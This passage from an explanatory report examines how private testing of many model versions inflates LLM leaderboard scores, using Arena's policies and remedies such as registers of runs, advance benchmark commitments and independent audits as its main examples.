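The best score is almost certain to be at least one standard error too high (99%), and it is rarely more than three too high (4%). On average it is 2.00 standard errors too high. The average rises quickly with the first few versions and slowly after that:

| Equally good versions tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

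On a fixed benchmark the inflation is smaller, because the versions answer the same questions and the errors in their scores are correlated. If that correlation is $\rho$, the figures in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves them, so the score of the best of 27 versions would be one standard error too high.

On Arena, two standard errors amount to fewer points when models have more votes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the inflation from 27 versions at 45 points when each model had about 163 votes. With 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard, the projected inflation fell to 10 points. A model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of match-ups, but the leading models are close together. If the top model beats the 20th in 58% of match-ups,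 as Hays and colleagues reported, about 56 points separate them, and a 10-point difference corresponds to three or four places.

A leaderboard can inflate its winner's score even if nobody hides anything, because the top model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and re-ranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders' shared score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Private testing adds to this inflation.

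### Arena's reply and later policy

Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases, which stops developers from simply reporting their highest test score. The blogger Simon Willison objected that developers can still choose which version to release after seeing all the scores.

In a longer reply, Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, though elsewhere in their paper they give about 50 points from 20. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, the 100-point gain came entirely from the researchers' assumption about how widely scores would vary. Arena's own simulation, with 50 identical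 versions and 3,000 votes, produced a gain of about 11 points. Messing's estimate for 27 versions supports the lower figure, since both imply a standard error of about 5 points.

Arena also argued that choosing the best of several versions is legitimate when they differ in quality, because benchmarks are meant to help people find the best model. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds random error with the same standard deviation. The winner's score will be about 28 points above the versions' average, with half of the difference due to quality and half to luck. Arena is right that the half due to quality isn't an error. However, a rival who could test only one version couldn't make the same choice, and readers can't see how many versions did worse.

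The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025 Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly available version.

Arena has since changed its rules several times. In May, the site, then called LMArena, published its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), which introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The site also promised a public list of retired models. In September, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced a "preliminary" label for every model that had been tested anonymously before release.

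Under the policy that Arena (2026) updated in April, developers can still test several versions privately, withdraw them and receive the results confidentially. Once testing of a public model starts, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. A private test needs at least 1,000 votes. Messing's figures imply that, with that minimum, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 18 points too high. If the winner then received 2,000 new votes, pooling them with the old ones would leave about 6 points of inflation, while counting only the new votes would remove it. Neither method would show readers the scores of the other 26 versions, which is why Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

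### Independent runs of a fixed list

Epoch AI counters cherry-picking by using its own runs and independent leaderboards, which both report scores "regardless of outcome". This is the strongest remedy for the benchmarks it covers, because a developer can't hide a result that someone else will publish.

But coverage is limited. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI had run only five of the benchmarks itself, three of them in mathematics, and it chose only benchmarks that were easy to run. The compiler's choices can also reintroduce selection. When a model had several scores under different settings, the study used the highest, which favours models that people have tested many times.

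Cost is the main obstacle to a longer list. At $2,000 a run, testing 84 models on 20 benchmarks would cost about $3.4 million. A cheaper option is a random audit. For each new model, the leaderboard could pick one omitted benchmark at random, run it and publish the score. For 84 models, this would cost $168,000. The audit would fill few gaps, but it would estimate how far omitted results fall below prediction on average, which a sensitivity analysis otherwise has to assume. Developers would also know that the leaderboard might run any benchmark they omit and publish the score.

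### Advance commitments and registers of runs

A developer can commit to a list of benchmarks before testing the final model. This takes almost no effort, and a missing result from the list is much more suspicious than one from a benchmark the developer never committed to. For tests of dangerous knowledge, where a high score is a cause for concern, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly suggests that developers state publicly, before testing, what sort of results would indicate a substantial increase in risk.

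The practice is very rare, however. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a benchmark's advance plan, and the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. A commitment also doesn't cover benchmarks that come out later, and a developer who has already tested an early version can leave the subjects it did poorly on off the list. Leaderboard operators could reduce that problem by writing the list themselves.

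A register of runs records every test when it starts, whatever the result. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the tests itself, kept a public history of 10,019 requests from 1,663 organizations. Yang and Chen found that 3.2% of the organizations submitted at least 27 models, and that only 2 of 4,000 sampled records were marked as deleted. Keeping such a register takes little work because the leaderboard's software can create it automatically.

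A leaderboard's register can't record runs made elsewhere, though. Anyone with a copy of a public benchmark can test 50 versions privately and submit one. A register is complete only if the questions are private and every run has to go through the leaderboard. Yang and Chen suggest asking developers to declare how many versions they considered and to provide a record that they fixed that set of versions before seeing any results, but they point out that a declared number proves little by itself. A leaderboard can also test the winner on new questions, since luck on the first set won't carry over.

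### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, or one without its safety filters, unless the developer gives them access. Access can also come with conditions that an evaluator won't accept. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, declined to submit its private questions under Anthropic's data-retention rule. For sensitive tests, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers share the full details with an independent third party, who would publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

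Giving an outside evaluator access to a model helps against selective reporting only if the evaluator chooses the tests and can publish bad results. A developer that picks the evaluator, the benchmarks and the results to release can be as selective as before. Evaluators also have limited staff, so they are likely to focus on the best-known models, which leaves smaller developers with fewer independent scores.

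### What to print beside each rank

A leaderboard can show gaps in what developers report without running any tests. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes that each submission include a standard file describing the run, and that the leaderboard show, next to the score, which fields the developer filled in. It also suggests grouping results from the same test software so readers can see which ones are comparable.

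For missing results, the most useful additions are coverage, a reason code for each gap, the source of each score, and the range of ranks the model would have under other rules. Here is how that might look for three models from earlier examples, with invented sources:

| Rank | Model | Score | Coverage | Reason for gaps | Source of scores | Rank under other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70 | 4 of 4 | none | 4 independent | 1–2 |
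| 2 | B | 68 | 2 of 4 | 2 unreported, though the developer published both for its previous model | 2 developer | 1–3 |
| 3 | H | 65 | 4 of 4 | none | 1 developer, 3 independent | 2–3 |

The main ranking here uses linking to fill in B's missing scores. B would rank first under a renormalised average, and last if the missing scores counted as zeros or as the low end of their predicted range. A and H stay in the same order under every rule because both have complete results. Readers can see that B's position depends on the rule and that its developer could probably have supplied the missing scores.

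The range in the last column doesn't account for luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate a separate range for this by ranking the models again on random sets of tasks, and they recommend printing it beside the rank. On SWE-bench Verified, both leaders had an 80% range from 1st to 6th, and the benchmark couldn't separate a top group of 13 of the 173 models. A leaderboard should show the two ranges separately, because more test questions would narrow the range due to luck, but only the missing results would settle B's place under every rule.
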